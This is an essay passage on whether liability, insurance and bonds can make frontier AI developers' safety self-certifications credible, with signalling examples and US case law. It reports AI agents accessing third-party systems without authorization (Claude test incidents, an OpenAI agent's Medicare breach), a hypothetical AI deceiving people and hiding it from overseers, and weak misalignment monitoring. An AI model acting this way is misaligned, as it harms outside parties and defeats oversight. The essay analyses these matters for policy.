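# Can Liability and Insurance Make AI Developers' Self-Certification Credible?

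## What is self-certification, and why would liability make it more believable?

Self-certification is an AI developer's own published judgment that its system is safe enough for a particular use or level of autonomy, such as public release or work inside the company with less human supervision. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make these judgments about their own products and earn money when they conclude that a product is safe enough. Tort law and insurance have long dealt with people who profit from risks that fall on others, and some legal scholars want to apply both to AI developers.

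Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a recent example of self-certification in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the catastrophic risks its models posed as of mid-July, including those from misalignment, which means roughly that an AI system pursues ends its makers and users did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It supported that rating with eight claims, most of which it also graded in words. For example, its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is "low". If a model had a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had found, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, for instance that models may recognise a test more often than it believes. The certificate is therefore a probability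 judgment about one class of harm, from a particular set of models, at a particular date, and not a promise that the models are harmless.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

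That last doubt about methods matters more than the agreement. If a company's tests would quite likely rate the risk "low" even when it is not, a "low" rating should hardly change anyone's mind. The rating may well be true, but the report gives an outsider little reason to believe it.

### Who relies on the rating, and why they might doubt it

Customers rely on a developer's safety judgment when they connect a model to their own systems. Investors and governments also rely on it, as do people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real third parties during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and the connection was live.

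Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, until August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then turned up nothing else as serious. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, pointed out that the company had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

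Anthropic has marked itself down on both misalignment and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, up to April 2026, and Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February. Both downgrades are to Anthropic's credit, since a company that only flattered itself would not have made them. Still, anyone who relied on the February ratings was relying on judgments that Anthropic revised within half a year.

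A developer's profit motive is a reason to doubt its self-certification even if nobody lies. A risk rating depends on many smaller decisions, such as how long to test, which odd results to investigate, and when an ambiguous finding is good enough. People who gain from an early release have a reason to make each decision a little too leniently, and they may not notice they are doing it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster, though a catastrophic loss of control would harm both groups.

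Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers this by pointing to what the company has given up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin cites computing deals worth $500 billion and the company's abandonment of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei cites strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz grants that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if Anthropic made them all freely, they are evidence about the company's general character and only weak evidence that a particular rating of a particular set of models is correct.

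Developers could publish the evidence so that outsiders could judge it. Cotra wants much more of this, and argues that companies' present claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. But companies will only publish so much. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it was giving outside evaluators deep access instead.

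The evaluators' readers then face the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had happened. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Members of the public can compare the two opinions about the threshold, but they can see little of the evidence they would need to judge which is right.

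A financial commitment can be public without revealing trade secrets. If a developer, or someone who has inspected the developer, stands to lose a lot of money if the rating proves wrong, outsiders may have a reason to take the rating seriously without reading the transcripts.

### What a tort claim involves

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives car accidents, trespass and medical malpractice as examples in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Tort liability is the legal duty to compensate the people one has wrongfully harmed, who enforce it by suing.

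*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company deploys an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

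In an ordinary lawsuit the participants would have to establish four things:

- **Duty.** The law required the defendant to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in their position.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that care, perhaps by skipping a test that a sensible developer would have run.
- **Causation.** The failure led to the illness, and by a route direct enough for the law to recognise.
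- **Damage.** The participants suffered a real loss.

In the United States a judge decides what the duty is, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it.

Those are the elements of negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the participants don't have to prove that failure. They still have to show that the defendant's activity caused their loss, but a developer has to pay even if it did everything a reasonable company would do. American law applies strict liability to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous, among other things.

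Weil prefers strict liability for frontier AI. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and a reasonable-care standard only requires a company to adopt well-established precautions. Strict liability makes the company pay for every harm, so it also has a reason to invent new precautions. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil replies that, properly applied, it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. That seems right, but applying it properly requires courts to put roughly the right price on the harm and the company to be able to pay it.

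The two rules also treat a self-certification differently. In a negligence trial, the developer's safety judgment and the testing behind it are a central part of the dispute, because the jury has to decide whether it was reasonable to go ahead. Under strict liability, the quality of that judgment hardly matters to the verdict, because the developer has to pay if it was wrong and someone got hurt. So strict liability may do more to make a developer careful, but a negligence suit may reveal more about how careful it was.

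If the participants win, they receive a total of $10 million in compensatory damages, which aim to make up for the loss. Courts can also award punitive damages, to punish or deter. Under current American law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensatory award. Weil wants courts to award them more widely, in cases where a modest harm could easily have been a catastrophe.

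Liability has little effect on a defendant who cannot pay, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. A company worth $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether it causes $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so the law gives it no further financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

### Liability insurance and bonds

A company with liability insurance pays an insurer a regular fee, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay damages the company comes to owe to others. The deductible is the part of any loss that the company must pay before the insurer pays anything. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a kind of loss the insurer will not pay for, such as harm the company caused on purpose.

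Suppose, with invented figures, that the clinical-trial developer has a policy with a $1 million deductible and a limit of $50 million above it. On the $10 million judgment, the developer pays $1 million and the insurer pays $9 million. If the judgment were $80 million, the insurer would pay $50 million and the developer would owe the first $1 million and the last $29 million. If the developer did not have the money, the victims would not receive the full amount. If the policy excluded harm from AI systems, the insurer would pay nothing in either case.

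Before agreeing to any of this, the insurer underwrites the risk, which means assessing it and deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. Underwriting continues after the first policy is signed. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that commercial liability cover usually runs from year to year and that a large change in the business prompts a fresh assessment. For an AI developer, such a change might be a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model.

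Insurance creates what economists call moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers use deductibles partly to counter this, because the company then still bears some of the loss. An insurer can also raise the premium or insist on precautions, but only if it can see what the company is doing.

With a bond, the company, or a guarantor acting for it, pledges a sum in advance and loses it if a specified harm occurs. The terms can name almost any event that people can check. For example, a developer could pledge $100 million, to be forfeited if one of its models breaks into an outsider's computers, whether or not anyone proves negligence. The company is also more likely to bear the loss itself than with insurance, because a guarantor that pays out will normally try to recover the money from the company. But the sum is fixed, so once the $100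 million is gone, the bond gives the developer no further reason to limit the harm.

### Changing conduct and informing outsiders

Liability could make self-certification more believable in two ways. The first is by giving developers an incentive to be more careful. Weil compares this with driving. Someone who expects to pay for a crash has a reason to slow down, put the phone away and skip unnecessary trips. Similarly, a developer that expects to pay for harm to strangers has a reason to test for longer or wait for better tools. If this works, a rating of "low" is more likely to be true, because the developer has done more to make it true.

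Liability might make self-certification more believable by letting outsiders infer more from it. If a developer would publish "low" even when it privately thought the risk was high, outsiders learn nothing from the claim. A financial stake might distinguish that developer from one that believes the risk is low, because a promise to pay for harm is more expensive for a company that expects more of it. Signalling theory covers the conditions under which this inference holds. An insurer's premium might also be informative, because the insurer has money at stake when it judges the risk.

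Liability can make developers more careful without making their self-certification much more informative. If every frontier developer were strictly liable for all the harm it caused and could afford to pay, all of them would become more careful and the public would be safer. But outsiders would know little more about any given model than before, because developers with sound safety cases would face the same rule and publish the same certification as those that had fooled themselves.

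If a rule heavily fined developers for false statements about risk but did nothing else, a developer could truthfully announce that its new model is dangerous, release it anyway, and still comply. Outsiders would learn something important, but the developer would have no more reason to take care than before unless customers or regulators acted on the announcement.

Honest error is harder to deal with by either route. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, but they did not accuse it of hiding what it believed. A company can stake a fortune on a claim it sincerely but wrongly believes, and onlookers who treat the stake as proof will make the same mistake. Liability might still help over time, because a company that pays for its errors has a reason to build better tests, but it cannot enable a developer to detect risks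 today that nobody knows how to measure.

Another difficulty is that the rating METR reviewed concerns catastrophe, where losses could exceed what insurers will cover. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, and argues in the 2026 essay that a premium is an honest signal only where the insurer's own capital is at stake. Above that limit, Weil concedes, an insurer has no more to lose than a paid auditor. Weil replies that the precautions overlap, because tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. If so, insuring the smaller harms would also make catastrophe less likely. But outsiders would learn much less from that insurance about how likely catastrophe still is, which is what a rating of "low" is supposed to describe.

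## When does money at stake make a developer's safety claim credible?

Signalling theory began with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones before hiring them. A weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and a strong worker 2. Anyone can get an education, but a given amount of it costs a strong worker half as much as a weak one, counting both effort and money.

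Suppose the employer guesses that everyone with at least a certain level of education is strong, and pays them 2 instead of 1. Reaching that level costs a weak worker *e* and a strong worker *e*/2. Since the education raises anyone's pay by 1, weak workers won't get it if *e* is more than 1, and strong workers will if *e* is less than 2. So if *e* is between 1 and 2, only the strong workers get the education, and the employer's guess is right.

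Education doesn't improve anyone's ability in this example. The employer learns from it only because it costs weak workers more. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

A promise to pay for harm should likewise cost a developer more if its model is dangerous. Whether the difference is large enough to matter depends on the amounts of money involved.

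### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer can sell a new model only if it certifies the model as safe. Certifying earns the developer $2 billion. If the model fails, it causes $50 billion of harm, and courts make the developer pay in half of such cases. A safe model has a 1% chance of failing and an unsafe one has a 10% chance. Only the developer knows which kind it has.

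With the full $50 billion at stake, a developer with a safe model expects to pay 1% × 50% × $50 billion, or $0.25 billion. A developer with an unsafe model expects to pay ten times that.

| Most that courts can collect | Model | Expected payment | Expected profit from certifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Safe | $0.25 billion | $1.75 billion |
| $50 billion | Unsafe | $2.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
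| $20 billion | Safe | $0.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $20 billion | Unsafe | $1 billion | $1 billion |

If $50 billion is collectable, only the developer with the safe model certifies. Outsiders who assumed that safe and unsafe models were equally common would have put the chance of failure at 5.5%, and the certificate lets them lower it to 1%. If only $20 billion is collectable, perhaps because the developer owns no more than that, both developers certify and outsiders' estimate stays at 5.5%. The signal works only if 10% × 50% × the collectable sum is more than $2 billion, so the collectable sum must be more than $40 billion.

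The incentive to take care doesn't disappear at the same point. If only $20 billion could be collected, a developer that made its unsafe model safe would cut its expected payment from $1 billion to $0.1 billion, so it would spend up to $0.9 billion on the fix. The fix would prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm, so $0.9 billion is too little, but it could still pay for a lot of testing.

Even when the signal works, it is coarse. A developer certifies whenever its expected payment is below what it earns by certifying, which gives a break-even point:

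*break-even chance of failure = earnings from certifying ÷ (chance of having to pay × collectable sum)*

With $50 billion collectable, the break-even point is 8%. A certificate therefore rules out a 10% chance of failure but not a 7% chance, which few people would call low. It rules out less as certification becomes more lucrative. If certification earned $3 billion, the break-even point would be 12% and the developer with the unsafe model would certify too.

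The example also assumes that the developer can't sell the model without certifying it. If the developer could sell it uncertified and would owe the same damages either way, calling the risk "low" would cost nothing extra, and outsiders could learn about the risk only from the decision to sell. Making the claim itself cost money would require something like a bond that only certifying developers have to post.

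### Warranties, copyright indemnities and liability caps

A warranty is the most familiar promise to pay if a product turns out badly. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) concluded that a monopolist could not mislead first-time customers if it knew the product's quality and the customers reasoned carefully about what they saw.

A small example illustrates Grossman's algebraic argument. A machine is worth $100 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. The seller charges $100 and promises a full refund if it breaks, so the buyer neither gains nor loses in either case. The seller then offers to cut the price to $90 and the refund to $50. This loses the seller $10 on every machine and saves it $50 on every breakdown, so it gains only if more than one machine in five breaks. A buyer who works this out will conclude that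 the breakdown rate is above one in five, which makes the $10 discount too small to make up for the smaller refund. The buyer refuses, and the seller does best by returning to the full warranty.

A warranty can protect buyers without telling outsiders whether a product is good. In Grossman's model, sellers of good and bad machines all end up offering the same full warranty at the same price, so nobody can infer quality from the contract. Buyers don't need to, because the warranty covers their loss. But it doesn't compensate a stranger whom the machine injures, and the stranger can't learn the machine's quality from it either. Grossman contrasts this with Spence's 1977 model of producer liability, in which better firms offer larger warranties. Buyers in that model can tell good firms from bad only because they already know how warranties and quality are statistically related. Nobody has such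 statistics for catastrophic failures of AI models.

Prices might supply some of the missing information. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, notes that a seller offering a full warranty must charge enough to cover both production and expected claims. A maker of reliable goods can therefore undercut a maker of unreliable ones, unless reliability costs more to build in than it saves in claims. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, likewise treat liability as part of the cost of selling another unit, and therefore as part of what customers can infer from the price. But an AI model's safety would be hard to infer from its price, because expected liability is probably a small part of that price.

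AI companies have already made one promise that works much like a warranty. In late 2023 Microsoft announced its Copilot Copyright Commitment, which in effect insured customers against copyright violations by its AI tools. Trout, Dattani and Kvist report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that companies from OpenAI to Adobe were making similar offers within months. They think the practice spread because the promise was a credible signal of quality and made the tools easier to adopt. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and risk models for AI insurers, so they have a commercial interest in that explanation.

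A company with poor safeguards against copying might also have matched Microsoft's promise, because losing large customers would have cost it more than paying some claims. If only Microsoft had made the promise, customers could have inferred that it was more confident than its rivals. Once the others matched it, customers had protection but could no longer use the promise to tell the companies apart, much as in Grossman's model.

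Copyright is also a fairly manageable risk for a company to cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a model's reproduction of copyrighted material as an example of a small and frequent accident. A company can learn from experience how often those accidents happen. An offer to cover them is some evidence that the company has this problem under control, but almost none about whether the model would break into a stranger's network.

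Many software contracts limit how much money the seller has at stake by supplying the product "as is" and capping what the seller owes, often at roughly what the customer has paid. By Grossman's reasoning, customers should take a cap as a bad sign about the product. Suppose an AI developer rated its model's risk as low but would refund no more than a year's fees if the model wiped a customer's database. The developer would be refusing liability that, by its own rating, it should almost never have to pay.

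But sellers can have innocent reasons for a cap. Wehrt observes that warranties usually expire early and often exclude certain uses, because the buyer's behaviour also affects whether the product breaks. An AI developer likewise can't control which files a customer lets an agent access. Grossman was still surprised that sellers don't offer more warranties, given that insurers cover many of the same risks. Where every seller uses the same standard clause, customers can't tell from it whether a particular seller has something to hide. A cap in a customer's contract also doesn't normally limit what the developer owes to strangers, because they never agreed to it.

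### Developers that don't expect to pay, or don't mind

In the worked example, courts make the developer pay in half of cases. That share matters as much as the size of the damages. Even if the developer can pay all $50 billion, its certification stops being credible once courts hold it responsible in fewer than 40% of cases. At 25%, a developer with an unsafe model expects to pay only $1.25 billion, so it certifies. Victims may be unable to prove which system harmed them, and poor logs could make this harder. Developers with poor safety probably also keep poor logs, so those that most need deterring may also be the hardest to hold liable.

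A developer might also value something else more than the money. Trout argues that people who run frontier developers describe advanced AI as deciding the fate of humanity, and that they seem to mean it. Someone who believes this could accept a large expected loss to avoid finishing second, especially if they think the world would be worse off with a rival in front. In the example, a developer that valued staying in the race at even $1 billion would certify an unsafe model, since its total gain of $3 billion would exceed the $2.5 billion it expects to pay.

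Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. Trout's gut feeling is that they wouldn't, even at $80 billion, though holding cash is not the same as expecting to lose it. Trout's more ordinary reason for doubt comes from Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric's model of firms that could go under because of either an accident or poor profits. In the model, when poor profits are the greater danger, firms take less care than their limited assets alone would suggest. An AI start-up that is losing money and has to impress investors this year may be in that position, since falling behind would probably put it out of business sooner than a lawsuit would.

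The people who make a decision may be gone before the company has to pay for it. Trout quotes John Downer, who has written about catastrophic technologies, on how managers hold their posts for only a few years while such accidents are very rare. Suppose an executive has an even chance of having left the company and sold their shares before any judgment arrives. That executive would then count the $2.5 billion expected payment as only $1.25 billion, while the $2 billion of earnings arrives in time for the next bonus. Insurance could help, as Trout notes, because a higher premium comes due while the same people are still in charge.

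### Developers that are wrong in good faith

So far the developer has known whether its model is safe. Suppose instead that its model is unsafe but it sincerely believes the chance of failure is 1%. It expects to pay $0.25 billion, the same as the developer of a safe model, so it certifies. Raising the amount courts can collect does little to deter it. A developer that knows the true risk is 10% won't certify once courts can collect more than $40 billion, but one that believes the risk is 1% would still certify unless they could collect more than $400 billion, eight times the harm.

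Liability therefore removes the liars from the pool of certified developers but leaves the mistaken ones in it. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have safe models and 50 have unsafe ones, and that 10 of the 50 with unsafe models sincerely think their models are safe. With $50 billion collectable, 60 developers certify, and their average chance of failure is 2.5%. That is an improvement on the 5.5% average for all 100, but the 10 mistaken developers account for two-thirds of the expected failures. If all 50 developers with unsafe models sincerely thought they were safe, everyone would certify and the average would be 5.5% again, however much money was at stake.

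Wehrt's account of warranties distinguishes production slips, which affect only a few units, from design defects, which affect every unit. A seller that knows about a design defect won't offer a warranty, but one that doesn't know about it will offer one by mistake. Wehrt suggests that this is why the literature on warranties concentrates on production slips. If training has produced a hidden misalignment in an AI model, it is closer to a design defect, because every copy of the model has the same learned parameters.

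Sincere error may be common. Trout points to research showing that start-up founders tend to be more optimistic and overconfident than most people, and notes that venture capital rewards long shots. This evidence is about founders in general, and evidence about how well AI developers forecast their own failures would be better. Optimism in Trout's sense is compatible with worry about AI as a whole, which some developers' leaders have expressed. Trout cites a 2023 remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Optimists can judge the average risk correctly and still believe that their own risk is below average. A founder who started a company because the others seemed careless is quite likely to believe this.

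Even if developers judge the danger correctly on average, competition can favor those that underestimate it. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Trout suggests that, similarly, the developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

Suppose five developers each have a model with a true 10% chance of failure, and they estimate that chance at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. Their estimates are right on average. But if the break-even point is 8%, only the developers with the two lowest estimates certify, so both certificates the public sees rest on underestimates. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one will underestimate the risk by enough to certify. Trout notes that this would happen even if all the developers were altruists,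 so better financial incentives can't remove the problem.

Experience corrects mistakes about frequent harms faster than mistakes about rare ones. Spence's employer keeps hiring people, sees how well they work and revises its guess about education. A developer that releases a model with a 10% chance of failure will usually see nothing go wrong. That result is only 1.1 times as likely with a safe model as with this one, so it should barely change anyone's mind, but an overconfident developer may well take it as confirmation that the model is safe.

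Liability gives developers some reason to check their own beliefs, but the reason is strongest for those that already have doubts. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is unsafe. If the model is unsafe, a perfect test would save the developer an expected $500 million, so the test is worth 30% of that, or $150 million. The same test is worth $25 million to a developer that puts the chance at 5%, and nothing to one that has no doubt.

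The best way to deal with an overconfident developer is probably to make its costs depend on someone else's estimate of the risk. Suppose the law required the developer to insure the full $50 billion, and an insurer charged $2.5 billion, just enough to cover its expected payout. The developer might think this absurd, since by its own estimate the cover is worth only $250 million, but certifying would now lose it money. This works even if the developer remains overconfident about safety, as long as it responds to the price. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a developer that thinks the premium is ten times too high won't choose to buy it.

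Trout gives several reasons to expect better estimates from insurers. Their business depends on pricing risk, and surviving insurers seem to have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain, which protects them against their own winner's curse. Regulators also make them plan for rare disasters. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

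At the amounts insurers will cover, price alone may not stop an overconfident developer from certifying an unsafe model. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, twice Weil's figure. In the example, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover on the unsafe model would be $1 billion. The overconfident developer would add $0.15 billion for the liability it expects above the limit, and would still certify. To stop it, the insurer would have to refuse cover or insist on changes to the model first.

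The insurer must also be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. If it couldn't, and thought the two equally common, it would charge every developer about $1.4 billion for the full $50 billion of cover. All of them would pay and certify, and the public would learn nothing from their having insurance. Trout concedes that insurers, like developers, lack accident data, but replies that insurers would at least look at the catastrophic risks that developers tend to neglect.

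## Can injured people make AI developers pay under present law?

In the worked example, outsiders could learn something from a developer's certificate only if courts made the developer pay in more than 40% of the cases where its model failed. Nobody knows the real figure, because American courts have decided very little about AI. Most of the prominent suits concern chatbots and the people who confided in them. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports few precedents on who owes damages when agents acting on their own cause harm, or on how careful a developer has to be.

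In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

An Australian who sued in California would probably face an argument about which country's law applied. If the court applied American law, the portal's operator would have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss to recover any money it had spent on an investigation and repairs. Any patients whose records the agent had opened would have to prove the same four elements.

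### Following the claim through court

American law generally requires people to take reasonable care when their own conduct puts others, including strangers, at risk of physical harm. It requires much less when the harm results from someone else's decision. People ordinarily have no duty to prevent or warn of another adult's crime unless they have a special relationship with one of the people involved, as a therapist has with a patient.

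OpenAI is relying on that limit in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The portal's operator would have a better argument on duty, because the agent itself broke in. OpenAI could hardly blame an outsider's choices if its own staff had given the agent its task, but its position would be closer to the one in Florida if a customer had told the agent to break in.

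To prove breach of duty, the claimants must name something a reasonable developer would have done differently. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $200,000 check of the agent's network access would have cut the chance of a $50 million security breach by one percentage point. The check would have prevented $500,000 in expected harm, so a jury could well find that skipping it was careless. The live internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests is a real lapse of this kind.

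Breach is much harder to prove if the developer did everything that the industry normally does. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard training and testing on a model, and someone then gets around its safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

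Weil compares this with a driver who runs somebody over. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. With AI, a court would probably look at how a developer tested its model, but not at the decision to train or release it at all, which is what a self-certification tries to justify. So a negligence trial could reveal a lot about a developer's testing without the court ruling on whether the developer should have gone ahead.

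To prove causation, the claimants must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the break-in. Most of the evidence would probably be in OpenAI's own logs, and some victims of AI won't know there is anything to look for. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, the victim may never learn what part AI played.

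The claimants' chances also depend on which missing precaution they blame. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 admission that nobody can explain in any detail why a generative AI system produces one output and not another. Claimants would therefore struggle to prove that different training would have kept the agent out of the portal. They could more easily prove that a closed network connection would have kept it out, regardless of why it sought access.

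The harm must also be a reasonably direct and foreseeable result of the developer's conduct, and a user's deliberate crime can break that causal link. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of a model it had let anyone download. It would not be liable merely because its published model helped other companies catch up, which pressured a frontrunner into releasing something dangerous.

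The portal claim might fail on the last step, which is loss. Negligence law mainly compensates injury to people and damage to property. Courts usually reject strangers' claims for purely financial losses, partly because one accident can cost many people money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away.

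The operator might recover its repair costs if it could show that the agent had damaged its systems. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims of hacking sue for some investigation and repair costs. But the Act requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent does something nobody told it to do. A patient who only feared misuse of their records would have trouble in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a mere risk of future harm is not enough to sue for damages.

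Even if the claimants won, they would receive little in damages if the effects were minor. A break-in can therefore cost a developer very little even when it is strong evidence that the developer doesn't control its agents. Weil's remedy, punitive damages for near misses, would require a change in the law.

### When a customer was running the agent

A customer who gave an agent reckless instructions, or more access than it needed, may share the blame. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

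If a jury finds both the developer and the business that used its agent careless, it normally assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose a stranger loses $10 million, and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the business and 30% on the developer. In some states the developer would owe only $3 million. In others the victim could collect the whole $10 million from the developer, which would then have to recover $7 million from the business. California uses the second rule for financial losses such as medical bills and the first for pain and suffering. If the business is a small firm that can't pay, the state's rule determines whether the developer or the victim bears most of the loss.

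### Is a chatbot a product?

A claimant who can't prove carelessness may still be able to sue under strict product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. California has let bystanders as well as buyers bring such claims since 1969. But as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, the doctrine covers tangible products, not services, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court filings as "a software-based service".

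Lawyers were arguing about whether software is a product or a service long before chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a 1984 California tax case in which the court decided that a software supplier had sold a service, even though the customer received the software on punch cards.

The most important AI ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Setzer had been using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims including strict liability and negligence go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the passage that treats the app as a product when the claims concern defects in its design "rather than ideas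 or expressions within the app". On this reasoning, the defect could be a missing age check but not a character's opinions about death.

The company had also argued that users have a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's speech. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech.

Neither a jury nor an appeal court reviewed these rulings. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so later defendants can argue the point again. Google did so in May, when it asked a California court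 to dismiss another suicide case, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, 2026, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*).

Courts have split in the same way over social media. National Law Review describes how a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge assessed each disputed feature separately. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the feature-by-feature approach to AI. That may be right, but *Garcia* is a single ruling that never reached an appeal, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

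*Raine v. OpenAI* may produce a more useful answer. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed it in San Francisco in August 2025. In February 2026 the court coordinated it with eleven other suits, whose plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for psychological harm and say that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), there were 33 suits by December, and a central question in the litigation is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

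Most of these suits are about harm to users. One case is closer to a stranger's claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a state suit is over whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while a federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Soelberg's suicide. In April a federal judge refused to halt *Lyons* in favour of the state case.

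Families can also win without a court classifying the software as a product, because negligence applies to services too. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Product liability might not help with the Medicare portal anyway. OpenAI might not have supplied a product to anyone if it had been running the agent itself, and product liability, like negligence, usually excludes purely financial losses.

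### Suing over the safety claims themselves

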